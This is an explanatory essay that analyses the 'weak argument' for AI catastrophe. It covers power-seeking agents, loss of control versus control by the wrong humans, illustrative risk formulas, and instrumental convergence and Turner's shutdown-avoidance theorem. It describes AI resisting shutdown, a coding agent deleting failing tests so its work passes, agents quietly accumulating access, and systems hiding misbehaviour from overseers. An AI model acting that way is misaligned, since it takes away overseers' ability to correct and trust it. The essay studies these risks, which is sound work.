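# The "weak argument" for AI doom: power-seeking agents, few second chances, and the people who would control AGI

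## What the argument says and the terms it uses

The "weak argument" for AI doom is that advanced AI will probably lead to catastrophe whether or not people manage to control it. The reasoning is as follows. Companies are building AI systems that pursue goals by themselves, and very capable ones will tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. People will try to steer these systems but may fail. Mistakes will be hard to undo, because a system with enough power can block attempts at correction, and so can a person who controls one. If the steering fails, AI systems will end up running the world, and if it works, a small group of the wrong people will.

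The loss-of-control branch is the half of the argument in which steering fails and AI systems take power. The human-control branch is the half in which steering works and the controllers, the people whose instructions the most powerful AI systems would follow, cause the catastrophe. Many writers worry about one branch or the other. The weak argument joins them, so someone who trusts engineers to keep AI obedient still has to consider who would give the orders.

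### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays. A system that could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and learn an unfamiliar job from the manual, all about as well as the staff, would come close. The leading AI companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years. Its *The Problem* (2024) describes the companies' goal as AI that can do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to delicate social situations.

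Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. According to MIRI, programs that play the board game Go went in about a year from never winning a match against even the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. Superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, business and war.

Many people who expect superintelligence also expect it soon, but it is possible to hold the first belief without the second. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists three claims common among people who work on AI safety: that AI will shortly do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. He points out that each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far. The weak argument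 depends on the view about direction and much less on the view about speed, though speed does affect how many mistakes people would get to correct. The argument may not even require superintelligence, if a very large number of AGI systems working together could overpower the people and institutions that restrain them.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on its surroundings. A chatbot that lists the flights to Lisbon is not much of an agent. A system that takes the instruction "get me to Lisbon by Thursday for under 300 euros", compares fares, pays for a ticket and rebooks when the airline cancels is one. To have a goal in this sense, the system doesn't need to want anything. It has to keep choosing actions that lead to Lisbon, and find another route if one is blocked. The mathematician Timothy Gowers once discussed extinction with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the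 best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that his main objection at the time was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all, but the definition of an agent used here doesn't require wants.

Suppose the booking system asks for standing access to its user's bank account because that makes booking faster. This is power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence that widen what an agent can later do. The motive can be innocent, as it is here. The argument is about the danger from much more capable agents that seek power for the same sort of reason when people are obstacles to it.

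Steering is everything people do to make an AI system act as they intend, including training it, monitoring it and shutting it down. A system is aligned when its goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. Suppose a coding agent is told to make a program pass its tests, and it deletes the tests that fail. The agent is misaligned because nobody wanted it to do that. An engineer who notices the deletion in a log, restores the tests and retrains the agent is steering it. People can steer a misaligned system for quite a while by supervising it closely, so misalignment does not by itself mean that they have lost control.

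Calling an AI system aligned in this sense does not imply moral approval. A system that finds dissidents for a dictator, exactly as the dictator intends, is aligned with the dictator. Some writers reserve the word for AI with good values, and under their definition the human-control branch can look like a contradiction, because it involves aligned AI bringing about a catastrophe. The narrower definition avoids this contradiction, so the fourth part of the argument makes sense.

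Catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including lasting tyranny. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. If a world government used AI to find and crush every opponent forever, that would count, even if most people lived out their lives. Such a government is an example of lock-in, a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer change. Unlike them, the survivors of the pandemic would have a second chance, which is an opportunity to notice a serious mistake and correct it before the harm becomes permanent.

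A definition this broad makes it harder to know which outcome someone means. When Gowers discusses the risk, he keeps to extinction, so the reader always knows which event he has in mind. The essay *varieties of doom* objects to using one word for many different outcomes, partly because people who stop believing in one outcome shift their anxiety to another, so discussion rarely changes anyone's mind. Defenders of an argument with two branches can do the same, moving to human tyranny when rogue AI looks less likely and back to rogue AI when tyranny looks less likely. The only way to prevent this is to specify which branch each piece of evidence bears on.

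### Two senses of "weak"

The "weak" in "weak argument" is meant in the logical sense, not the everyday sense of an argument whose evidence does not support its conclusion. In logic and mathematics, a claim is weaker than another if the other implies it and the reverse does not hold. For example, "it will rain in Leeds this week" is weaker than "it will rain in Leeds on Tuesday afternoon". If the claim about Tuesday is true, so is the claim about the week, so the weaker claim is always at least as probable. Similarly, the weak argument is supposed to assume less than its better-known rival, and so to have a better chance of starting from true premises.

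The essay *Set Sail For Fail?* holds that a case for a conclusion should use only "the minimal set of premises required to establish it". It therefore leaves out the science-fiction elements of AGI. To show that even a limited system could be dangerous, it imagines one that starts out close to the best it can ever be, so there is no runaway self-improvement, and that somebody has given an explicitly harmful goal. The essay acknowledges that such a system poses a smaller set of dangers than AI that keeps improving itself.

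*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* has two premises. The first is that AI will probably change every aspect of life faster and more dramatically than anything since our species began. The second is that rapid and dramatic change is hard to steer precisely, especially when the technology is new and powerful nations, companies and individuals want different things from it. Neither premise mentions power-seeking or superintelligence, and a reader could reject most of the literature on AI risk and still accept both. The essay concludes only that the change could turn out to be very bad for human flourishing. It deliberately gives no probability and treats talk of precise numbers as a distraction.

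For some purposes a possibility is enough. Gowers notes that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. But the four-part argument concludes that an outcome is "likely", and no number of premises of the form "this might happen" can establish that.

The name "weak argument" also makes the argument sound more modest than it is, because it assumes less than its rival about AI but more about people. It can leave open whether steering AI will work, but it has to assume that the wrong people will control AGI, and that they will be wrong enough to cause a permanent disaster. That is a rather bold claim about people nobody can yet name, and the rival argument doesn't need it.

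As for why the two senses get confused, a premise that assumes very little can easily look like a premise that does very little. An exchange from 2016 shows how. Yudkowsky had offered, as one step in a case for worry, the premise that AI is not automatically nice. A reply at Econlib (2016), an economics website, called this "a flimsy reason to worry", on the ground that no creature or group is automatically nice, humanity included. That is hardly a denial of the premise. It is a complaint that the premise is so easy to grant that the conclusion does not follow, and the reply proposed a replacement: AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. So the original premise was weak in the logician's sense, and the objection was that it left the argument weak in the everyday sense. Both can be true together. (Logan Zoellner has the everyday sense in mind in *Most arguments for AI Doom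 are either bad or weak*.)

The rest of that reply holds up surprisingly well today. Its author found the stronger premise plausible, but only because many governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose, and he thought this no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. In effect, he set aside the loss-of-control branch and dismissed concern about the human-control branch.

### Where the four parts come from

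A search found no text that sets out all four parts under the name "weak argument", so the four-part form is a reconstruction from works that each supply a piece.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) states the claim about power-seeking most fully. It gives a six-premise argument that AI agents will bring about an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith treats intelligent agency as an extremely powerful force. He argues that if agents much more intelligent than people have problematic objectives, they would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans to achieve them. The claim that people will try to steer and may well fail is close to the second premise of *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, in which many powerful parties pull in different directions.

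In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Utilitarians believe that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, whoever enjoys it. Most suspicion of the people who would control AGI concerns greed or love of power, whereas Hendrycks fears people who act on a moral theory. In both cases, the danger comes from AI that does what the people in charge want.

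A comment in a 2026 discussion under the LessWrong post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* comes closest to stating the whole argument in one place. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and LessWrong is a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk.) The commenter asks whom a superintelligence would be aligned to, and distrusts every candidate: the heads of the AI companies, the government and the voting public. The commenter also fears mistakes that nobody can repair. Several twentieth-century democracies elected leaders who destroyed them. Germany is a democracy again, but a society that made the same mistake with superintelligence might never get the chance to recover. Others in the discussion had a higher opinion of the likely controllers. The comment differs from the weak argument on one important point, because the commenter holds that controlling a superintelligence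 is impossible. The commenter therefore considers human control only hypothetically, to show that success would be no comfort, whereas the weak argument treats it as something that could well happen.

### The stronger claim, and the worry about misuse

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the better-known case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, a bestseller published in September 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists the book's admirers, from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. MIRI holds the same position, that humanity should expect to die out if researchers build superintelligence with roughly today's methods and understanding of AI. The argument is that AI will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals,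 and that this would be lethal. On this view, it hardly matters who owns the superintelligence, because nobody will control it.

Different evidence would therefore undermine each case. Proof that present methods can reliably align a superintelligence would refute Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim but leave the human-control branch of the weak argument intact. The weak argument would be seriously weakened by proof that the likely controllers would govern decently or soon give up their power, which would not affect the stronger claim.

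By contrast, some people worry only about misuse. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), the journalist Carl Franzen finds the prospect of AI wiping out humanity less worrying than that of "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". He wrote this in September 2026, after a researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic and the company's head of alignment science had put the chance of AI-caused extinction within a decade above 10%. Misuse overlaps with the human-control branch, but most misuse would be survivable. A gang that runs frauds with AI, or even an army that commits a massacre with it, does terrible harm that the rest of the world can still respond to. The usual defences against misuse are training models to refuse dangerous requests and shutting out abusive customers, and neither restrains the AI company itself or a government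 that takes it over.

The physicist Michael Nielsen's view is somewhere between these camps. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI goes rogue. He thinks many people who find rogue AI implausible wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He adds that much alignment research, however well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, work to reduce the risk in the loss-of-control branch can increase the risk in the human-control branch.

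## The premises, how they fit together, and what probability they give

The reconstructed argument has four premises:

1. People will build powerful AI agents, and agents of that kind will tend to seek power.
2. People will try to steer these agents, and may fail.
3. A serious mistake will be hard to undo, whether an AI system or a person ends up with too much power.
4. If the steering works, the controllers will be the wrong people.

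The conclusion is that catastrophe is likely.

This is a dilemma in the logician's sense, because the same conclusion follows whether steering fails or works. Both cases use the premise about undoing mistakes, which somebody could accept for AI systems and reject for people.

The overall chance of catastrophe is a weighted average of the chance if steering works and the chance if it fails. If both are above one half, so is the average, whatever the weights. The argument can therefore leave open whether steering will work, but only if catastrophe is more likely than not in both cases.

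In practice, steering would probably be patchy, so it counts as a failure here only if AI agents gain and use power that people did not mean them to have, on a scale that threatens human control in general. Anything short of that counts as success, including a messy world in which engineers keep catching systems that misbehave.

### A formula for the risk

Five numbers are enough to turn the premises into a probability:

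P = a × [f × u + (1 − f) × b × v]

Here a is the chance that people build powerful agents, and f is the chance that steering them fails. If steering fails, u is the chance that nobody can undo the failure, so the term for the loss-of-control branch is f × u. If steering works, b is the chance that the controllers are disastrous and v is the chance that nobody can undo their rule, so the term for the human-control branch is (1 − f) × b × v. Power-seeking has no letter because it affects both f and u. If an agent ignores its instructions but has no use for power, its maker can recall it as a faulty product.

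Nobody has measured any of these inputs. The three rows below are illustrations, chosen to show how the answer moves.

| Case | a | f | u | b | v | From loss of control | From human control | Total | Total if steering never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 13.5% | 6.3% | 19.8% | 9% |
| Pessimistic | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 53.2% | 11.4% | 64.6% | 38% |
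| Optimistic | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 1.2% |

In the middle case, there is a 30% chance that steering fails and a 50% chance that such a failure is permanent, which gives 15%. There is a 70% chance that steering works, a 20% chance that the controllers are then disastrous, and a 50% chance that the disaster is permanent, which gives 7%. The sum is 22%, and multiplying it by the 90% chance that anyone builds the agents gives about a 20% chance of doom.

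If somebody solves steering completely, f is zero and the loss-of-control branch disappears, but the risk only falls to 9%. This is because the futures in which steering would have failed now carry the same risk from bad controllers as all the others.

Better steering lowers the total only if u is larger than b × v. Someone might expect people to recover from most AI failures (u = 0.2) but distrust the controllers (b = 0.5, v = 0.8). With a and f as in the middle case, perfect steering would raise that person's total from 31% to 36%. This resembles Nielsen's worry that well-meant alignment research can add to the danger.

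The inputs have to be surprisingly high to make catastrophe "likely". Someone who answers 50% to all five questions gets a 19% probability of catastrophe. If all five answers are the same, each has to reach about 73% before that probability passes 50%.

The full dilemma, on which catastrophe is likely whether or not steering succeeds, is even harder to establish. Even if powerful agents are certain to arrive, b × v has to exceed one half, so if b and v are equal, both must be above 0.7. In the pessimistic case, b × v is only 0.4, and more than four fifths of the total probability of doom comes from loss of control. Someone with those views thinks doom is likely, but mostly for the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give.

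The formula's estimate is too low because it leaves out what happens after a mistake is corrected. People who shut down a rogue system would presumably build another one and run the same risks again. If they kept trying, and every attempt had the odds of the middle case, the total probability would be about 25% instead of 20%. But people might learn from a narrow escape, which would improve the later odds.

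### Why the inputs are not independent

The five numbers share causes, so they can't simply be estimated separately. The clearest shared cause is recklessness, which raises both f and b. A company that skips safety tests to beat a rival is more likely to lose control of what it builds, and its managers are also less fit to hold unchecked power.

Suppose the leading developers are equally likely to be careful (f = 0.1, b = 0.1) or reckless (f = 0.5, b = 0.3), with the other inputs as in the middle case. The averages of f and b are still 0.3 and 0.2, but the risk is about 9% with careful developers and 29% with reckless ones, so a single figure of 20% describes neither situation.

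The average of those two results is 19%, slightly less than before, because reckless developers lose control of their AI more often, and a would-be tyrant cannot use an escaped AI to rule. The right value for b is therefore the share of disastrous controllers among developers who succeed in steering their AI, which in this example is 17% rather than 20%.

The total risk is higher if recklessness also makes mistakes harder to undo, as it plausibly would. If u and v are both 0.3 for careful developers and 0.7 for reckless ones, the risks become 5% and 41%, and the average is 23%. On these assumptions, making developers more careful is very valuable because it reduces the risk on both branches, whereas a better steering technique reduces it on only one.

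### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith did a sum of this kind in 2021, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true. All of them concern the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them (65%).
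2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
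6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The five percentages multiply to 5.4%. Carlsmith's overall figure was about 5%, so he must have thought permanent disempowerment would very probably be a catastrophe. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

Quite small changes to the inputs can raise the estimate from 5% to 10%. Anyone who is now certain that companies can build such systems and have strong reasons to do so can replace the 65% and the 80% with 100%. The other three figures then give 10.4%, without any new pessimism about alignment.

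Carlsmith's doubts were about what happens once the systems exist. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and thought that a system pretending to be better behaved than it is would be a fairly specific failure. He also expected a good number of warning shots, which are harmful but survivable incidents that reveal a danger in time. He noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from disempowering everyone.

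He acknowledged that the final figure depends partly on how many premises the argument is divided into, because people are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability. To check for this, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of things going well. He also worried more broadly that the whole story was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He added that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for being worried about AI.

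On the other hand, his figure is a lower bound even for the danger he was studying, because the catastrophe could still happen if some premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

All six premises concern AI systems that take power against people's intentions. Carlsmith acknowledges that there are many other ways to worry about AI, and he leaves out the human-control branch. A rough estimate of that branch can use his first two premises for a, which gives 0.52, and his next two for f, which gives 0.26. With the middle case's values for b and v, the branch adds nearly four percentage points, which would raise his total from about 5% to about 9%. On those assumptions, taking Carlsmith's 5% as the risk from AI as a whole would leave out almost half of it.

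### The multiple-stage fallacy

The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog used the same method in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated a 2.6% chance of doom from misaligned AI. A long rebuttal by Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, lists the blogger's five ways humanity could avoid it. The blogger gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, the blogger gives a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe and, if it doesn't, a 70% chance that better methods will. If those fail too, the blogger gives a 60% chance that people catch the AI doing something alarming and shut it down in time, and a 20% chance that the AI couldn't defeat humanity even if nobody shut it down. Doom requires all five to fail, and the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

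Yudkowsky has a name for what can go wrong here, the multiple-stage fallacy. He divides it into three mistakes, and Harms finds all three in the review:

- People do not change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have gone badly.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so that not every listed stage has to happen.
- They give every stage a middling probability, and with enough stages this makes anything look improbable.

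Harms shows how misleading the method can be by running it in the opposite direction. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and someone gives each year a modest-sounding 99% chance of survival. The chance of being killed at some point is then 63%, even though dividing the century into years adds no information about AI.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, saying that he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier escapes had failed. He also pointed to the opposite error, in which people forget to multiply and so find a long, detailed story more convincing than they should. Both points are fair. Some outcomes do require many things to go wrong, which makes them less probable.

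But it is hard to work out what follows from the condition that the earlier escapes failed. If ordinary training has failed to make superintelligent agents safe, alignment is a hard problem, and the better methods are less likely to work. The failure may also mean that the AI is good at hiding what it is doing, which makes it harder to catch. If these considerations lower the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 40%, the answer becomes 7.8%, three times the original. Harms has good reason to distrust the 2.6%, but identifying the fallacy is not enough to determine the right number.

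Harms's complaint about overlooked routes bears more directly on the weak argument. People could build a superintelligence that faithfully serves somebody evil. A single power-hungry system could hold the world hostage even if almost all the others were aligned. Or people could lose control gradually, by being outcompeted or by giving up what they value in order to keep up. Bentham's Bulldog did consider the first route, which is close to the human-control branch. According to Harms, he gave it a probability of 8%, about three times his figure for misaligned AI, so he is fairly worried about it despite his reputation for optimism about AI doom.

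Harms also objects to counting a global ban, which lowers the value of a in the formula, as a reason for a low estimate. Someone who reports a low P because they are sure governments will step in is relying on other people to be alarmed. If that estimate led everyone to relax, it would no longer be accurate.

The weak argument is less prone to the fallacy than a single long chain, because it multiplies only three factors on the loss-of-control branch and four on the human-control branch, and adds the two results. But adding can also mislead, because someone who keeps thinking of more branches and gives each a few percent without good reason can make the total as high as they like.

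### Is the argument worth one bit?

Logan Zoellner doubts that such reasoning should change anyone's estimate much. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, he describes the bad arguments as long lists of claims with little evidence, and he ignores them completely. The weak ones amount to the claim that AGI will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that AGI could therefore doom us all. He counts all the weak ones together as one bit of evidence because he thinks most of them are the same argument in different words.

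Zoellner starts from a probability of 13%, taken from the prediction market Manifold, and says that one bit of evidence raises it to 30%. The correct figure is about 23%. One bit doubles the odds, and a probability of 13% means odds of 0.13 to 0.87, or about 0.15 to 1. Doubling gives 0.30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.30 / 1.30. He seems to have read the doubled odds as a probability. The correction helps his case, since he was arguing that the weak arguments move him only a little. He also meant the result as an upper bound, because it assumes that nobody betting on Manifold had already heard the arguments. His own range is 2% to 20%.

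Most of the interesting replies are about the starting point. One commenter agreed that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad but said the same of the arguments for survival. No species has ever designed something smarter than itself, so there are no past cases to count, and this commenter therefore starts from around 50%. The commenter counts permanent dystopias as doom, as the weak argument does. Another replied that Zoellner treats poor evidence for doom as good evidence for safety.

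The same single bit of evidence raises 13% to 23%, 50% to 67%, and 1% to just under 2%. The starting point therefore matters far more than the evidence, and 50% is not neutral, because it comes from dividing the future into two outcomes, doom and survival. If somebody instead divided it into extinction, lasting tyranny and a decent future, and was equally ignorant about all three, they would start with a two-thirds chance of catastrophe. Manifold's figure at least reflects some thought by people with something at stake, although another reply to Zoellner denied that a betting market is an expert consensus.

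Zoellner also wants a good argument to fit into a sentence or two, because every extra step is another chance to be wrong. Some commenters objected that many of the sentences in a long argument are explanations that the conclusion doesn't depend on. Others answered that leaving a premise unstated doesn't make it more likely to be true. That seems right, and it applies to the weak argument, which takes only a few sentences to state but needs all five inputs to be fairly high.

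As a bare outline, the four-part argument perhaps provides less than one bit, since most people who follow the subject have already heard its parts. Zoellner's other test, that each claim be either obvious or backed by evidence, is more useful because evidence about how AI agents behave, or about who is likely to control them, could move an estimate by much more than one bit in either direction.

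### Estimates by individuals

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He added that the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His colleague Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

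Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the current risk low, and qualifies his estimate with the words "without proper safeguards". Other accounts give the figure without that condition. If the 10% applies only to a world that neglects safeguards, the overall chance of extinction is lower. The estimate is narrower than P because it covers only extinction within ten years. Anyone who holds it should therefore give a higher figure for catastrophe in the broad sense, which includes tyranny and has no deadline.

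Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to publishing such numbers at all. Most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title take it for an expert estimate. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, whereas nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn about them, but thinks they can do so without making up a probability.

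He is right that these figures are personal judgments and that the public may not hear them that way. But "serious" is also a judgment of size, and a vaguer one. Carlsmith asked readers to hold his own numbers very lightly, but he defended giving them because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would make it harder for people to find out where they disagreed. That seems a good reason to publish the inputs as well as the total, since readers can't tell from "10%" alone whether the speaker distrusts the engineers or the people who employ them.

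A single total can also hide how much one person's estimates vary. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as saying that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments. It also quotes him as saying, in April 2024, that he actually thinks the existential threat is more than 50%. The second remark has no time limit and may cover more than extinction, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but a newspaper could quote either one as Hinton's view. MIRI's own expectation of extinction assumes that people build superintelligence, so it concerns the bracketed part of the formula and gives no value for *a*.

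In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, responds to Coxon's warning on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus tells readers not to worry about that scenario and thinks the constant attention to such fantasies has made AI's real harms worse, though he values Coxon's testimony about what people inside the two companies believe. His argument is about extinction by about 2030, so someone could agree with him and still accept the weak argument, which sets no date and doesn't require anyone to die.

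In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) complains that he usually can't tell whether philosophers who dismiss the risk think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable, and argues that uncertainty calls for caution and research when the stakes are this high. By that standard, even the optimistic case's 2.7% would justify a great deal of work.

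Gowers wrote in October 2026 that until recently he had worried more about climate change than about AI. He then agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who had announced that he was leaving mathematical research immediately after winning a Fields Medal. Gowers joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had put off reading about the subject, partly because he feared what he would feel obliged to do if he came to believe, say, that there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years. When he read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he finished it within a day and found it better than he had expected. He now thinks that his old objections were the kind that occur to people when they first meet the subject, and that they have well-known answers. Those answers may have rebuttals, and he says he is far too uncertain to persuade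 anybody of a particular position.

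## Why a capable agent might seek power

The first premise of the weak argument is that powerful AI agents will tend to seek power. The usual argument for this is the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different final goals (things they pursue for their own sake) would find many of the same means useful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has a reason to keep itself running, even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake. A robot that makes paperclips has the same reason.

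Stephen Omohundro put forward the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists the means that they and others have proposed, including survival, resources, information, self-improvement, keeping one's options open and protecting one's final goals from change. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, for example, has a reason to protect that goal, because it can expect fewer paperclips if somebody rewrites it to want as few as possible. Most of these means are forms of power or ways of getting it, so discussions of AI risk tend to group them all as power-seeking.

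### Three claims in one thesis

Bostrom calls a means convergent if having it would make the agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two halves of that inference and adds a further claim that the case for catastrophe requires:

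1. Power would help with a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Hardly anyone disputes that power is useful. Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, says that it helps with objectives "almost by definition". But a capable agent won't necessarily seek power whenever it would be useful, because most agents care about more than one thing. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He is happy to be paid every month, which is a mild form of power-seeking, and few people go much further. Hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, and most people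 would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

The loss-of-control branch of the weak argument does need something like the claim about permanent disempowerment, but a weaker version than Thorstad's would suffice. The claim doesn't have to hold for a wide range of agents, since one badly flawed model could be enough if companies ran millions of copies of it. No single agent has to seek total power, either. If many agents each kept slightly more access than their work required, and nobody took it back, people could lose control without any system having planned it. The human-control branch needs none of the three claims, because it concerns the danger from AI that does as it is told.

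### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, as Turner also does in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A very small decision tree can show the main idea.

Imagine a robot that can either stay on or let somebody switch it off. If it stays on, it can go to the kitchen or the library, and it then remains there.

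```
start ──┬── switch off ─────── Off
        │
        └── stay on ────┬───── Kitchen
                        │
                        └───── Library
```

Suppose that one of the three endings is worth 3 points to the robot, another 2 and another 1, but an observer has no idea which is which. There are six possibilities:

| Off | Kitchen | Library | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
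| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six because two of the three possible endings require the robot to stay on. This is true even if the robot doesn't value its own existence. With nine rooms instead of two, staying on would be best in nine cases out of ten.

Turner and colleagues give a formula for the power an agent has in a state s:

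Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward the agent gets in that state, and V* is the total reward it would collect from then on if it acted as well as possible. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because power is about what the agent can do later, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula gives the robot a power of 2 if it is switched off and about 2.7 if it stays on.

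The general theorem covers any environment with a finite number of states. It compares a roomy state with a cramped one, where the roomy state offers at least the same patterns of future movement once the places involved are relabelled. If the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the roomy state has more power under at least as many of the shuffled versions as the cramped state does. A companion theorem covers an agent that has to choose between two regions it can't reach in any other way. Entering the roomier region is the best choice at least as often as entering the other.

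An agent that has been shut down has about as few options as possible, because it can never leave that state. Most reward functions, in this special sense of "most", therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally and adds up rewards over time, and that the world consists of a fixed list of states. These assumptions are quite restrictive, and Tarsney thinks such assumptions limit how much theorems of this kind can support a thesis about almost any goal in almost any situation. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Turner and one of his co-authors later extended the results to some agents that act less than optimally, and other researchers extended them to agents that learn their own goals.

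The bigger difficulty in applying the theorem to trained models is that developers choose the data and grade the model's answers to make some goals much more likely than others, rather than picking a reward function at random. A finished language model also may not be maximizing a reward function. The training procedure used reward to adjust the model, but that doesn't establish whether the model then pursues reward, or anything else, so consistently.

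### What the count leaves out

Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that a count of shuffled values is very weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the numbers, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more shuffles of his values would make him prefer a crime. But the number of such shuffles doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because he didn't get his values by shuffling. Thorstad argues that, similarly, a superintelligent system with decent training and some ability to learn morality wouldn't need luck to prefer being switched off to disempowering humanity.

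This seems right as a criticism of the theorem alone, but it assumes that training works reasonably well, which many people who worry about AI deny. The theorem may still help show what to expect if training leaves an agent's goals largely to chance.

Another of Thorstad's objections imagines that, instead of switching off, an agent can enter Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the robot from the earlier example has only its two rooms outside, the best of the twelve endings is in Dreamland five times out of six. Turner's theorem would then favor going to Dreamland. If real agents would behave like this, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, counting states is a poor guide to its behavior, including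 its behavior towards the off switch.

Thorstad leans towards the second answer, which seriously weakens the counting argument but not Russell's simpler one. The coffee robot avoids being switched off because it can't fetch coffee when it's off, however many states that involves. It would stay out of Dreamland for the same reason. So we can't tell whether an agent would resist shutdown without knowing something about what it is trying to do.

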